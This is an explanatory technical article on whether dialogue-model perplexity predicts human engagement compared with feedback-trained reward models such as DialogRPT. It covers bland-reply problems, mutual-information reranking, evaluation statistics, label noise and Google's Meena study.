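# Dialogue perplexity as a predictor of human engagement, and how it compares with measures learned from feedback

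## What perplexity and engagement mean in dialogue

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts a text. The model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and its perplexity is low when it gave high probabilities to the words that came next. Engineers have used this measure to develop dialogue systems since the mid-2010s, when neural networks began to write whole replies. They train models to lower it, use it to compare models, and sometimes use it to choose among candidate replies.

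A reply engages someone if they answer it, upvote it, call it interesting or return to talk more. Perplexity doesn't directly measure any of these reactions, but a link between perplexity and engagement is plausible. Dialogue models learn from conversations between people, so the replies they assign high probability resemble what people tend to say, and people may mostly say what others like to hear.

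Researchers disagree about how strongly perplexity is linked to human engagement. Some treat falling perplexity as good evidence that a conversational model is improving. Others have compared the perplexity of replies with the votes they received on social media, found almost no relationship, and turned to models that learn directly from human feedback. Still others find that a model's probabilities contain information about people's preferences, but that extracting it requires a method other than ranking replies by perplexity.

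### From token probabilities to perplexity

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a context c (the conversation so far), the model outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To score an existing reply r, the model computes the probability of each token in r, given c and the reply's earlier tokens. The product of these probabilities is p(r | c), the probability of the whole reply. *DialoGPT* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) uses this product to train a Microsoft dialogue model on 147 million exchanges from Reddit.

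Products of many small numbers shrink quickly, so practitioners add up logarithms instead and call the sum the log-likelihood. It falls with every further token, which puts long replies at a disadvantage merely for being long. Perplexity corrects for this by averaging over the n tokens of the reply and then undoing the logarithm:

perplexity(r | c) = exp( −(1/n) × [log p(r₁ | c) + log p(r₂ | c, r₁) + … + log p(rₙ | c, r₁ … rₙ₋₁)] )

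Two invented replies of four tokens each show the arithmetic.

| | Token probabilities | Probability of the reply | Average log-probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply X | 0.2, 0.5, 0.25, 0.4 | 0.01 | −1.15 | 3.16 |
| Reply Y | 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.0001 | −2.30 | 10 |

A model that spread its probability evenly over ten tokens at every step would have a perplexity of 10. The lowest possible value is 1, for a text in which the model gave every token a probability of 1. Because perplexity averages over tokens, it can rank replies differently from raw likelihood. A ten-token reply with the same perplexity as reply X has a total probability of 0.00001, a tenth of reply Y's, so it would rank last by raw likelihood but level with X by perplexity.

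### Scoring a model and scoring a reply

Perplexity depends on both a text and a model, and much confusion arises when writers don't make clear which of the two they are holding fixed. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in the textbook chapter *N-gram Language Models*, describe a toy language whose only words are red, green and blue. Model A gives each word a probability of one third, while model B gives red 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each. On the string "red red red red blue", A has a perplexity of 3 and B has a perplexity of 1.89, so B predicts that string better. If the string is changed to five blues, B's perplexity rises to 10. The first comparison ranks two models on the same text, while the second ranks two texts under the same model, so the quality of the second ranking depends on how good B is.

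Engineers rank models by held-out perplexity. They keep some human-written text out of training, then compute each model's perplexity over all of it. Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020), who introduced Google's Meena chatbot in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, describe the result as how accurately the model "anticipates what people will say next". In *N-gram Language Models*, Jurafsky and Martin compare three simple models trained on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and tested on another 1.5 million. Perplexity was 962 for the model that ignored the preceding words, 170 for the one that looked at one preceding word, and 109 for the one that looked at two. Perplexities are comparable only between models with identical vocabularies, because splitting text into different tokens changes both the probabilities and the number of them. Jurafsky and Martin also warn that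 lower perplexity usually goes along with better performance on a real task but does not guarantee it, so only a test on the task can confirm an improvement.

Perplexity can also be used to rank replies. In *Dialogue Response Ranking Training with Large-Scale Human Feedback Data*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2020) hold DialoGPT fixed and use its perplexity to order human replies to the same Reddit context. Because people wrote all of these replies, a higher perplexity means that a reply is less typical of the text the model learned from.

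Using perplexity to evaluate a model differs from using it to score a single reply, because a model can predict conversation well on average and still assign high perplexity to excellent replies. If people give a thousand different answers to a question equally often, a model that predicts human conversation perfectly gives each answer a probability of 0.001. No model could have lower held-out perplexity, yet this one gives every answer a poor score, including the best.

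The choice of model also matters more now than it did in 2020, because most chatbots are trained further after they learn to predict text. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, examined seven pairs of openly available models. Each pair consisted of a base model, trained only to predict text, and the same model after instruction tuning, which turns it into an assistant. On five collections of conversations, the base models gave human turns about the same perplexity as turns they had generated themselves. The instruction-tuned models gave their own text a very low perplexity and human text a markedly higher one. So a reply's perplexity under a base model roughly measures how close it is to ordinary human writing, while its perplexity under an assistant model partly measures how close it is to that assistant's own style.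 To interpret a reported perplexity, readers need to know which kind of model produced it.

### Bland replies

Problems with probable replies appeared in the first neural chatbots. In *A Neural Conversational Model*, Vinyals and Le (2015) trained a network to maximise the probability of each answer given what came before it. The network had lower held-out perplexity than a model that predicts each word from counts of short word sequences, with 17 against 28 on film subtitles and 8 against 18 on chats from an IT helpdesk. But Vinyals and Le wrote in their abstract that they had optimised "the wrong objective function", because people talk to exchange information, usually over many turns, and the training only concerned the next step. They also acknowledged that the answers were short and sometimes unsatisfying. For example, the program answered that it didn't know when it was asked about the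 purpose of emotions.

In *Building End-To-End Dialogue Systems Using Generative Hierarchical Neural Network Models*, Serban, Sordoni and colleagues (2015) took three-turn exchanges from film scripts, gave a model the first two turns, and searched for the third turn with the highest probability. Most of the results were generic, such as "I don't know" or "I'm sorry". The model had the lowest perplexity of all those they tested, 26.81, against 53.30 for the best word-counting model. When they instead drew replies at random in proportion to their probabilities, the replies contained plenty of topic-specific words and often seemed to stay on the subject.

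That contrast indicates that the model had learned specific replies, but searching for the single most probable reply missed them. As an invented example, suppose that 95 per cent of people would answer a message with something specific, spread evenly over a thousand wordings, and the other 5 per cent would all write "I don't know". Each specific wording then has a probability of just under 0.001, while "I don't know" has a probability of 0.05. A system that always picks the most probable reply would therefore say "I don't know" every time, although only 5 per cent of people would.

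Serban and colleagues also suggested that they had too little data, that two turns of context were perhaps too short, and that punctuation marks and pronouns dominated the training because they made up most of the tokens. Jiang and de Rijke (2018), in *Why are Sequence-to-Sequence Models So Dull?*, collected the existing explanations and added over-confidence. In the networks they trained, the top probability kept rising as a reply went on, so an early generic word made the next one more likely. They proposed penalising this confidence during training, and noted that nobody had yet published a test of whether this would help. These causes may all have been real in the small networks of the time. More data and longer contexts would have eased several of them, but would not change the arithmetic of the thousand wordings, which holds even for a perfect predictor.

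### Maximum mutual information and the reverse direction

Jiwei Li and colleagues located the fault in the objective. Their paper *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (2016) starts from the fact that "I don't know" is probable after almost anything. A good reply should be probable given this context and much less probable in general. Li and colleagues therefore proposed to choose replies by maximum mutual information (MMI), which in its weighted form, as Jiang and de Rijke set it out, subtracts a share λ of the reply's general log-probability:

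score(r) = log p(r | c) − λ log p(r)

With λ = 0 this is ordinary likelihood. As λ grows, common phrases lose more of their advantage. Suppose a bland reply has p(r | c) = 0.01 and p(r) = 0.008, and a specific one has p(r | c) = 0.002 and p(r) = 0.00001 (these numbers are also invented). The bland reply is five times as likely in this context, but the context has raised its probability by only a quarter, compared with a factor of 200 for the specific reply. Once λ passes about 0.24, the specific reply has the higher score.

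Bayes' rule turns this score into another form. It states that

p(r) = p(r | c) × p(c) / p(c | r)

and therefore

log p(r) = log p(r | c) + log p(c) − log p(c | r).

Putting this into the score and collecting terms gives

log p(r | c) − λ log p(r) = (1 − λ) log p(r | c) + λ log p(c | r) − λ log p(c).

The last term contains only the context, so it is the same for every candidate reply, and dropping it does not change which reply ranks highest. The remaining terms are a weighted mixture of two predictions, the reply from the context and the context from the reply. The survey *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018) describes the weight as a trade-off between how appropriate a reply is and how far it avoids blandness.

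Forward perplexity is the perplexity of the reply given the context, and reverse perplexity is the perplexity of the context given the reply. To compute reverse perplexity, researchers train a second model on the same conversations with context and reply swapped. (In work on text generators, the term instead refers to the perplexity on real text of a new model trained on generated text.) A bland reply has high reverse perplexity because it could have followed thousands of different messages, so it gives the model little help in predicting the actual one.

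Length also affects forward and reverse perplexity differently. Forward perplexity averages over the tokens of the reply, and their number varies between candidates. Reverse perplexity averages over the tokens of the context, which is the same for all candidates, so ranking candidates by reverse perplexity is the same as ranking them by p(c | r).

The algebra is exact only if all the probabilities belong to one joint distribution. In practice the forward and reverse models are separate networks, so their mixture only approximates the original score. The method also takes a lot of computation and tuning. Jiang and de Rijke point out that it needs the extra model, a length bonus, hand-set weights, and a long list of candidate replies. Li and colleagues kept 200 partial replies at each step of the search.

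Zhang and colleagues used a simpler version in DialoGPT. For each message, they sampled 16 candidate replies using the forward model's probabilities, then kept the one from which a reverse model of the same size could most easily predict the message. Re-ranking raised the share of distinct two-word sequences in the output from 26.3 to 45.6 per cent, compared with 63 per cent in human replies. Overlap with the wording of real human replies dropped slightly. Without re-ranking, the model still gave bland replies, even though Zhang and colleagues had removed replies made up almost entirely of very common three-word sequences from the training data.

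They also tried training the model to maximise p(c | r) directly. It soon learned to repeat the user's message, because a copy predicts the message better than any other reply, even though it is useless as a reply. Reverse perplexity therefore works for filtering candidates that are already sensible, but fails when a system can search freely for replies that lower it.

### What researchers count as engagement

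The term "engagement" covers several measurements of how people respond to a conversation. The most direct is a rating, in which someone reads or takes part in a conversation and marks on a scale how engaging it was. This is easily confused with ratings of other qualities. The judges who assessed DialoGPT compared replies for relevance, informativeness and how human they seemed, and the Meena paper's human evaluation scored sensibleness and specificity. A reply can do well on all five without making a reader want to continue the conversation.

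Researchers can also measure engagement by what people do, such as whether they reply, how long the conversation lasts and whether they return the next day. This behaviour is easy to record and needs no questionnaire. Gao and colleagues take two such measures from Reddit, where comments form a tree. Width is the number of direct replies to a comment, and Depth is the length of the longest chain of replies below it. If a comment has three direct replies and one of them has a reply of its own, the Width is 3 and the Depth is 2.

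People can also signal approval with an upvote, a thumbs-up, or a choice between two replies. Gao and colleagues measure approval on Reddit with Updown, the number of upvotes minus downvotes. In a small study outside Reddit, they also had five judges look at each of 1,000 pairs of machine-written replies and pick the one they would prefer to send or receive. That wording combines two questions, because a person may enjoy receiving flattery that they would never send.

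Behaviour and approval are only loosely related. Across Reddit comments, Gao and colleagues found a rank correlation (agreement between two orderings, from −1 to 1) of 0.86 between Width and Depth, but only 0.35 between Updown and Width and 0.33 between Updown and Depth. They guess that many readers upvote a comment and see no need to reply. A provocative comment can also start a long argument while receiving more downvotes than upvotes. A finding that perplexity does or does not predict "engagement" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which of these measures was used.

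### Feedback models

A feedback model learns from human reactions of this sort to score replies. It takes a context c and a reply r and returns a number, s(c, r), which should be higher for replies that people favour. Developers call it a reward model when they use its score as the target for training a chatbot.

People seldom supply such numbers themselves. They supply comparisons: this reply got more votes than that one, or this judge chose the left-hand reply. To learn scores from comparisons one needs a rule that connects the two, and the usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability of preference:

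P(r₁ preferred to r₂ | c) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[s(c, r₁) − s(c, r₂)]))

Two replies with equal scores each have a 0.5 probability of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring reply's probability to 0.73, and a lead of 3 raises it to 0.95. The formula can be derived by assuming that each reply has a true value, that every judge perceives this value with random error from a particular distribution, and that the judge picks whichever reply seems better at that moment. This derivation assumes that disagreement between people is noise around a shared scale. If reply 1 beats reply 2 with probability 0.73, and reply 2 beats reply 3 with probability 0.73, the model must predict that reply 1 beats reply 3 with probability 0.88, but the choices of two groups of readers with opposite tastes would not follow this pattern.

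The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 100 to the score of every reply to a given message would change no prediction, so comparisons between replies to the same message do not determine how a reply to one message should score relative to a reply to another.

For each recorded pair, the model scores both replies, and the formula uses those scores to give the probability of the outcome that people produced. Training adjusts the network to raise that probability, and the loss is the probability's negative logarithm. The loss is about 0.05 if the favoured reply scores 3 points higher than the other and about 3.05 if it scores 3 points lower, so confident mistakes have the largest effect on training.

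Gao and colleagues trained their feedback models, called DialogRPT, with a loss of this form. They paired replies only if both answered the same context and appeared within an hour of each other, because early comments and comments in busy forums collect more votes whatever their quality. The preferred reply had to lead by a set margin and could not have more downvotes than upvotes. They trained separate models for Width, Depth and Updown, which can rank the same replies differently. In their paper's example, the message is "I love NLP!" (natural language processing). The reply "Me too!" scores low on all three measures, a question about how NLP works gets the highest Depth score, and an offer of a free textbook gets the highest Updown score.

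Gao and colleagues initialised each of these feedback models with the weights of a DialoGPT model and added one layer that outputs the score. They compared the models with perplexity scores computed using DialoGPT and its reverse model. Both kinds of score therefore come from closely related networks trained on Reddit conversations, and they differ mainly in whether the later training targeted the words people wrote or the reactions those words received.

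## How a score is tested against human judgements

Researchers test whether a score predicts human judgement by collecting several replies to the same message and recording how people reacted to each one. They then compute the score for every reply and compare the ranking by score with the ranking by human reaction. The procedure is the same whether the score is a perplexity, the output of a feedback model or a word count, so the results are directly comparable.

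The replies have to answer the same message, since busy threads attract more votes whatever the quality of the comments. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, describe the alternatives in machine translation, where researchers either pool all translations or compute a correlation within each source sentence and average the results. In dialogue, the context takes the place of the source sentence. (Averaging each system's scores before comparing them gives a test of whole models, not of replies.)

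Gao and colleagues trained their feedback models on Reddit comments from 2011 and 2012, then tested each of their three measures on 5,000 pairs of replies from 2013. No post appeared in both the training and test sets.

### Accuracy and correlation

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the reply that people favoured has the better score. The table shows five invented replies to one message. Lower perplexity counts as better, so the reply with the lowest perplexity has rank 1.

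| Reply | Votes | Perplexity | Rank by votes | Rank by perplexity | Squared difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 18 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 12 | 36 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 9 | 12 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 24 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| E | 0 | 60 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Five replies make ten pairs. Perplexity orders seven of them correctly and gets A–C, B–C and B–D wrong, so its accuracy is 0.7. Kendall's tau is the number of correct pairs minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the total, which gives (7 − 3)/10 = 0.4. Without ties, tau equals 2 × accuracy − 1.

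Spearman's rho uses the differences in rank. For n replies without ties,

rho = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (n × (n² − 1))

and here that is 1 − 60/120 = 0.5.

Pearson correlation, written r, uses the raw numbers. It is the covariance of the two quantities divided by the product of their standard deviations, and measures how closely the points follow a straight line. With the sign of perplexity reversed, r is 0.50 in this table. If reply A had 400 votes instead of 40, r would drop to 0.37, while the other three measures would not change. Extreme values can also inflate r. In an example from Deutsch and colleagues, adding one distant point brings r to 0.99, while tau is 0.82. On Reddit, a few comments get most of the votes, so measures based on order are safer.

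Measures based on order have the opposite weakness, because they ignore the size of a difference. The pair D–E, four votes apart, counts as much as A–E, forty votes apart. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) criticises tau for this, because a tiny error can reverse the order of two nearly equal translations, and tau penalises it as heavily as a large one.

Evaluators therefore often report several measures. *Overview of the NTCIR-19 Automatic Evaluation of LLMs 2 (AEOLLM-2) Task* (2026), which describes a competition between automatic evaluators, uses pairwise accuracy, rho and a version of tau that allows for ties. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) recommends measures that have a clear meaning, tell good scores from bad ones, and rank them stably. Accuracy has the clearest meaning, but its value depends heavily on which pairs the researchers include.

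### Ties and U-shaped relations

People often find two replies equally good. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared assistant replies that drew on stored facts about them with replies that did not. They called the two replies about the same in 148 of the 821 judgements that the researchers kept. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025) notes that the usual definition of pairwise accuracy excludes such pairs.

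Excluding ties hides whether a score rates equally good replies the same. Deutsch and colleagues illustrate this with six translations that have human scores of 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One metric gives them 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, which gets a single pair wrong. Another gives them 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which assigns different scores to all six pairs that people scored equally. With ties excluded, the second metric has perfect accuracy and the first gets eight pairs out of nine right. Deutsch and colleagues prefer to count a correctly predicted tie as a success, which gives the first metric an accuracy of 0.93 and the second 0.60.

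Perplexity almost never produces exact ties, so it would do badly under this rule for a trivial reason. Deutsch and colleagues therefore count a metric's nearly equal scores as ties. They also found that ties can inflate a correlation. If a metric gives every item in a group the same score, the group's correlation is undefined, and researchers usually drop it from the average. When Deutsch and colleagues rounded a strong metric's scores to a few coarse steps, difficult groups dropped out and the average correlation rose substantially. An average over many contexts is therefore hard to interpret unless researchers report how many contexts it covers.

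None of these measures can detect a relation that changes direction. Suppose five replies have perplexities of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 and receive 1, 10, 20, 10 and 1 votes. Perplexity determines the votes exactly, yet r, rho and tau are all 0, and perplexity orders only four of the eight untied pairs correctly. *Towards a universal representation of statistical dependence* (2023) notes that rho and tau measure concordance, meaning whether two quantities tend to rise together, and that two quantities can depend on each other in other ways.

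In dialogue, votes could plausibly peak at middling perplexity, since people may dislike both clichés and gibberish. A rho near 0 is evidence against a steady trend, but it doesn't rule out such a peak. To check for one, researchers need to plot the votes against perplexity or fit a curve.

### How accuracy relates to correlation

Some papers report accuracy and others report correlation, so a way to convert between them is useful. If the score and the human judgement follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r, then for pairs drawn at random

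accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

To see why, take the differences between two replies in score and in human rating. The score orders the pair correctly when both differences have the same sign. These differences also have correlation r, and with suitable axes their distribution is a round cloud of points. One line through the centre of the cloud separates positive from negative score differences, and another separates positive from negative rating differences. The angle between the lines is arccos(r). The score orders pairs incorrectly in the two opposite wedges with that angle, which contain arccos(r)/π of the cloud. Subtracting this from 1 gives the formula.

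*The Bivariate Normal Copula* (2009) gives the corresponding expressions for tau, (2/π) × arcsin(r), and for rho, (6/π) × arcsin(r/2). Together they produce these values:

| Pearson r | Spearman's rho | Kendall's tau | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.53 |
| 0.3 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 0.7 | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.86 |

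Researchers often keep only pairs with a clear human preference, which raises accuracy above the values in the table. A score with a weak positive correlation often misorders two replies that people like almost equally, but does so less often as the gap between their human ratings grows. With r = 0.3, accuracy is 0.60 over all pairs, 0.53 for pairs with a gap of a fifth of a standard deviation, and 0.74 for pairs with a gap of two standard deviations, where the standard deviation is that of the gaps across all pairs.

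Gao and colleagues required a minimum gap in feedback, and their results fit this pattern. Their Width model had an accuracy of 0.752 and a rho of 0.357, but the formulas convert that rho to an accuracy of about 0.62. The conversion is rough because Reddit votes are far from normally distributed, but the minimum gap probably accounts for much of the difference.

An accuracy of 0.75 on clear pairs is thus no better than 0.60 on random ones if the underlying correlation is the same. *gec-metrics* (2025), which presents a software library for evaluating grammar correction, remedies this by grouping the pairs according to the size of the gap in human judgement and reporting agreement for each group. Accuracy on a benchmark can also mislead when its replies differ substantially from those that a chatbot produces during training, as *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns.

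### Standard errors

Measured accuracy also varies randomly between samples of pairs. For n independent pairs and a true accuracy of a, the standard error of the measured accuracy is the square root of a(1 − a)/n. For guessing, where a = 0.5, this is about 0.007 with 5,000 pairs and 0.016 with 1,000. Results usually fall within two standard errors of the true value, so guessing could easily produce an accuracy of 0.51 on 5,000 pairs, or 0.53 on 1,000. With 164 test items, an example in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), the standard error is 0.04.

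These figures are too small when pairs are related. In the table of five replies, reply A appears in four of the ten pairs, so one unusual vote count could affect all four. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) reports that standard errors that allow for related test questions can be more than three times as large as the simple ones. If they were three times as large here, 5,000 pairs of replies would carry about as much information as 560 independent pairs.

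Testing two scores on the same pairs reduces the error in the difference between them, because the same easy and difficult cases affect both. Suppose two scores have accuracies of 0.57 and 0.59 on the same 5,000 pairs. If the results came from separate samples of that size, the difference of 0.02 would have a standard error of 0.010. But if both scores are right or both are wrong on 80 per cent of the pairs, the standard error falls to 0.006, and the difference is much less likely to be due to chance.

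### Noisy labels

Human labels contain errors of their own. Judges misread replies or click the wrong button, and vote counts depend partly on who happened to be online and on the votes already cast. Suppose that a label identifies the reply people really prefer with probability q, and that the score picks that reply with probability a. If their errors are independent, the score and the label agree when both are right or both are wrong:

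observed accuracy = aq + (1 − a)(1 − q)

Rearranging gives

observed accuracy − 0.5 = (2q − 1) × (a − 0.5)

Noise therefore multiplies every score's lead over chance by the same factor. If q is 0.8, the factor is 0.6. A perfect score then has an observed accuracy of 0.8, a score that is right 90 per cent of the time has 0.74, and guessing stays at 0.5. *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026) applies the same formula to noisy comparisons in another field and notes that researchers can estimate the error rate only if it is below one half. Above one half, mostly wrong labels can't be distinguished from mostly right labels for the opposite preference.

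One way to estimate q is to ask people the same question twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants judged 75 pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply in 51 of the 75 (68 per cent). If each choice is independently right with probability q, two choices agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which equals 0.68 when q is 0.8. So no score could agree with more than 80 per cent of these choices on average.

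The ceiling on a score's accuracy is higher than the rate at which people repeat their own choices, though the two are easily confused. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports that its feedback model is 72.8 per cent accurate on clear preferences, and describes this as approaching the 73.9 per cent of such choices that participants repeated. But the repeat rate is lower than the ceiling because human error can affect either of the two choices being compared, while a score is tested against only one. Under the simple model, a repeat rate of 73.9 per cent implies a ceiling of about 85 per cent, so the feedback model has considerable room to improve.

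All of these ceilings are rough. With 75 comparisons, the repeat rate of 68.0 per cent has a standard error of about 5 points, so the ceiling could plausibly lie between 0.7 and 0.9. Using a single value of q is also a simplification, because participants repeated 73.9 per cent of the choices they had first marked as "much better" but only 58.6 per cent of those marked "slightly better". *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) similarly found that people making moral choices were less consistent on difficult scenarios and agreed less with one another. *Beyond correlation* (2024) recommends reporting results separately by how certain the human labels are, because an overall correlation can hide large differences between certain and uncertain cases.

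*Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) shows that the highest correlation a score can be expected to reach with people's average ratings is the square root of the correlation between two similar rounds of rating. If two rounds correlate at 0.49, this ceiling is 0.7. Researchers can estimate the ceiling from one round by working out how much of the variation in average ratings comes from disagreement between raters. Cumlin did this for a model that predicts how good speech recordings sound. Over all recordings, the model's correlation was 0.873 and the ceiling was 0.954. On recordings with bursts of distortion, the correlation fell to 0.392 but the ceiling fell only to 0.701, so noisy ratings explain only part of the drop in the model's correlation.

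Noise can make a good score look mediocre, but it does not explain a score at chance well, particularly when another score does well on the same labels. In the simple model, observed accuracy cannot exceed q, the share of labels that are right. Since Gao and colleagues' Width model reached 0.752, at least about 75 per cent of the Width labels must be right. A score that was truly right on 80 per cent of those pairs would then have an observed accuracy of at least 0.65. Noise could lower that to 0.51 only if about 52 per cent of the labels were right, and no feedback model could then have predicted them as well as the Width model did.

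### Agreement between annotators

When several people label the same items, researchers usually report how much they agree. Raw agreement can mislead, because two people choosing between two labels by coin toss would agree about half the time. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this. It is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected if the same labels were assigned at random, so perfect agreement gives 1 and random labelling gives about 0. If two annotators choose between two replies, use both options equally often and agree on 68 per cent of pairs, alpha is about 1 − 0.32/0.5 = 0.36.

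A dataset with an alpha this low can still be useful, because combining several annotators' judgements removes much of the noise. If five judges are each right 80 per cent of the time and err independently, their majority verdict is right 94 per cent of the time.

High agreement does not show that annotators are judging what the researcher wants to measure. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) used 1,600 machine-written news summaries that three experts and five crowdworkers had rated on the same four qualities. The crowdworkers' alpha was 0.49. The experts' alpha was 0.41 in the first round and 0.71 in the second, when they could see one another's earlier scores.

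Narayanan then had a language model rate the summaries. Its ratings correlated with the experts' averages at 0.43 to 0.61, depending on the quality being rated, but with the crowdworkers' averages at only 0.03 to 0.07. Each crowdworker's ratings correlated at more than 0.6 with the average of the other four, so the crowdworkers were not answering at random. The experts predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the language model did. As model size increased up to 64-fold, agreement with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while agreement with the crowdworkers stayed near zero.

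The two groups apparently judged different things, and each was quite consistent, so correcting for noise would not have exposed the problem. Narayanan concludes that a figure for agreement with humans means little unless the humans are identified. Similarly, a dialogue score that fails to predict Reddit votes could still predict the choices of paid judges.

### Fitted weights and trivial baselines

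Unlike plain perplexity, some scores have weights that researchers can adjust to fit human labels. A mixture of forward and reverse likelihood has one weight, λ, and Gao and colleagues' combined score has one for each of its three feedback models. If researchers choose the weights that work best on a set of pairs and then report accuracy on those same pairs, the reported accuracy will tend to be too high, because the weights partly fit noise in those pairs.

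Cross-validation tests a score on judgements that were not used to fit its weights. Gao and colleagues used a ten-fold version on the pairs that their five judges had compared. They divided the pairs into ten parts, fit the weights on nine, tested on the tenth, and repeated this until each part had served as the test. Related pairs need to stay in the same part. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* splits its data by participant, so the model could not gain accuracy by learning the tastes of the people it was tested on. In that study, a language model also drafted the criteria for comparing replies, and it was given only the training participants' choices.

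A score can pass all of these checks by picking up something trivial, such as reply length. Gao and colleagues built a baseline that predicts a reply's feedback from its length alone, using the average feedback that replies of that length received in the training data. Its accuracy on Width was 0.595. Reverse perplexity was less accurate, at 0.571, although that is about ten standard errors above chance if the pairs are independent. Another simple baseline gave each word the average feedback rank of the replies containing it, then averaged over the words of a reply. It ignores context and word order, but its accuracy was 0.596.

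The best trivial rule can also beat 0.5 because people favour one kind of reply. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants with a clear preference chose the reply written without stored facts 55.0 per cent of the time, so always choosing that reply is 55.0 per cent accurate. A language model acting as judge was 58.1 per cent accurate, and an existing reward model with access to the stored facts was 52.9 per cent accurate. With 291 pairs, the standard error is about 3 points, so neither clearly beat the rule. The study's own model was more accurate, but its two largest weights were for the number of headings and the relative length of the replies.

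Researchers can check whether a score measures more than length by comparing replies of similar length or by adjusting for length statistically. Narayanan adjusted for length because the language model's ratings tended to follow the length of a summary. Differences between the systems that wrote the summaries accounted for 39.5 per cent of the variation in the ratings before the adjustment and 36.9 per cent after it, so length explained only a small part of the differences in ratings between systems.

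## The case that lower perplexity means a better conversational model

Held-out perplexity lets chatbot developers compare two models without human judges, and perplexity is the quantity that training already reduces. To give a high probability to what a person says next, a model has to keep track of the topic and who said what, and use facts about the world. A model that loses track of the conversation spreads its probability over the wrong words, which raises its perplexity. So a model with lower perplexity should be better at following conversations and should write better replies.

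Supporters of this view also argue that bland replies come mainly from weak models. If so, replies should become more specific as perplexity falls, and developers would not need special objectives to make them specific.

### The Meena study

The classic evidence comes from Google's *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, published in January 2020. Google's researchers trained Meena, a single network with 2.6 billion parameters, solely to lower perplexity on 40 billion words of public social media conversation. Many other chatbots of the time combined hand-written rules, stored replies and other specialised components.

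"Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot" introduced the sensibleness and specificity average (SSA) to evaluate chatbot replies. Judges first decide whether a reply makes sense in context, and reject it if it is confusing, illogical, off topic or factually wrong. If it makes sense, they decide whether it is specific to that context. For example, if someone says "I love tennis", the reply "That's nice" makes sense but is not specific, because it would suit dozens of other messages. "Me too, I can't get enough of Roger Federer!" is both sensible and specific. SSA is the average of the percentage of sensible replies and the percentage of specific ones. A reply that makes no sense automatically counts as not specific, so in effect it scores zero, a sensible but generic reply scores half a point, and a sensible and specific reply scores a full point.

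To show why they needed the second question, the researchers built GenericBot, which answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Judges found 70 per cent of its replies sensible, compared with 62 per cent for DialoGPT. But none of its replies were specific, compared with 39 per cent of DialoGPT's, so its SSA was 35 per cent, below DialoGPT's 51 per cent.

Adiwardana and colleagues then trained many versions of Meena. They varied the number of layers and attention heads (the parts of the network that relate words to one another), the length of training, the type of network, and whether the model learned only from human text or also from another model's predictions. They tested the versions in two ways:

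- In the static test, each version replied to the same 1,477 contexts of one to three turns, and five crowdworkers judged every reply.
- In the interactive test, crowdworkers chatted with each version about anything they liked and judged its replies as they went. Each version had 100 conversations of 14 to 28 turns.

The results followed perplexity closely. In the static test, the R² between perplexity and sensibleness was 0.93, and it was 0.94 for both specificity and SSA. In the interactive test, it was 0.93 for SSA. R² is the share of the variation in one quantity explained by a straight-line relation with another, and it equals the square of the Pearson correlation. An R² of 0.94 means a correlation of about 0.97 between lower perplexity and higher SSA. If both quantities were normally distributed, the version with the lower perplexity would have the higher SSA in about 92 per cent of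 randomly chosen pairs.

Crowdworkers often disagreed about single replies, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.42 for sensibleness and 0.30 for specificity, but averaging over hundreds of replies removed most of that noise. When the researchers repeated each test seven times on the version with the lowest perplexity, its SSA had a standard deviation of only 2 points in the static test and 1 point in the interactive one. SSA also correlated strongly with crowdworkers' simpler judgements of whether replies looked like something a human might say, with an R² of 0.96 across several chatbots and a human comparison group.

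The strength of the link surprised Adiwardana and colleagues, because earlier studies had found that automatic measures such as BLEU, which counts the words a reply shares with a reference reply, agreed poorly with human judgement. Their best version had a perplexity of 10.2 and an interactive SSA of 72 per cent. People chatting with each other scored 86 per cent, and the researchers concluded that this score was "potentially within reach if we can better optimize perplexity".

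### Decoding and the choice of models

Every version in these comparisons used the same decoding method, the procedure for turning a model's probabilities into a reply. It drew 20 candidate replies at random, with a slight bias towards probable words, and kept the most probable candidate. Using the same method made the comparison fair, but SSA also depends on which method is used. When the researchers removed the bias from the best version and sampled only from the 40 most probable tokens at each step, its SSA rose from 72 to 74 per cent. Adding a rule that discarded candidates repeating earlier turns raised it to 79 per cent. Together, these changes closed half of the gap to the human score without changing the model's perplexity.

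The repetition problem also points to a limitation of held-out perplexity. About a third of the interactive conversations with the best version contained repeated turns towards the end. Held-out perplexity measures how well a model predicts conversations that people wrote, so it reveals little about how the model will continue a conversation full of its own replies.

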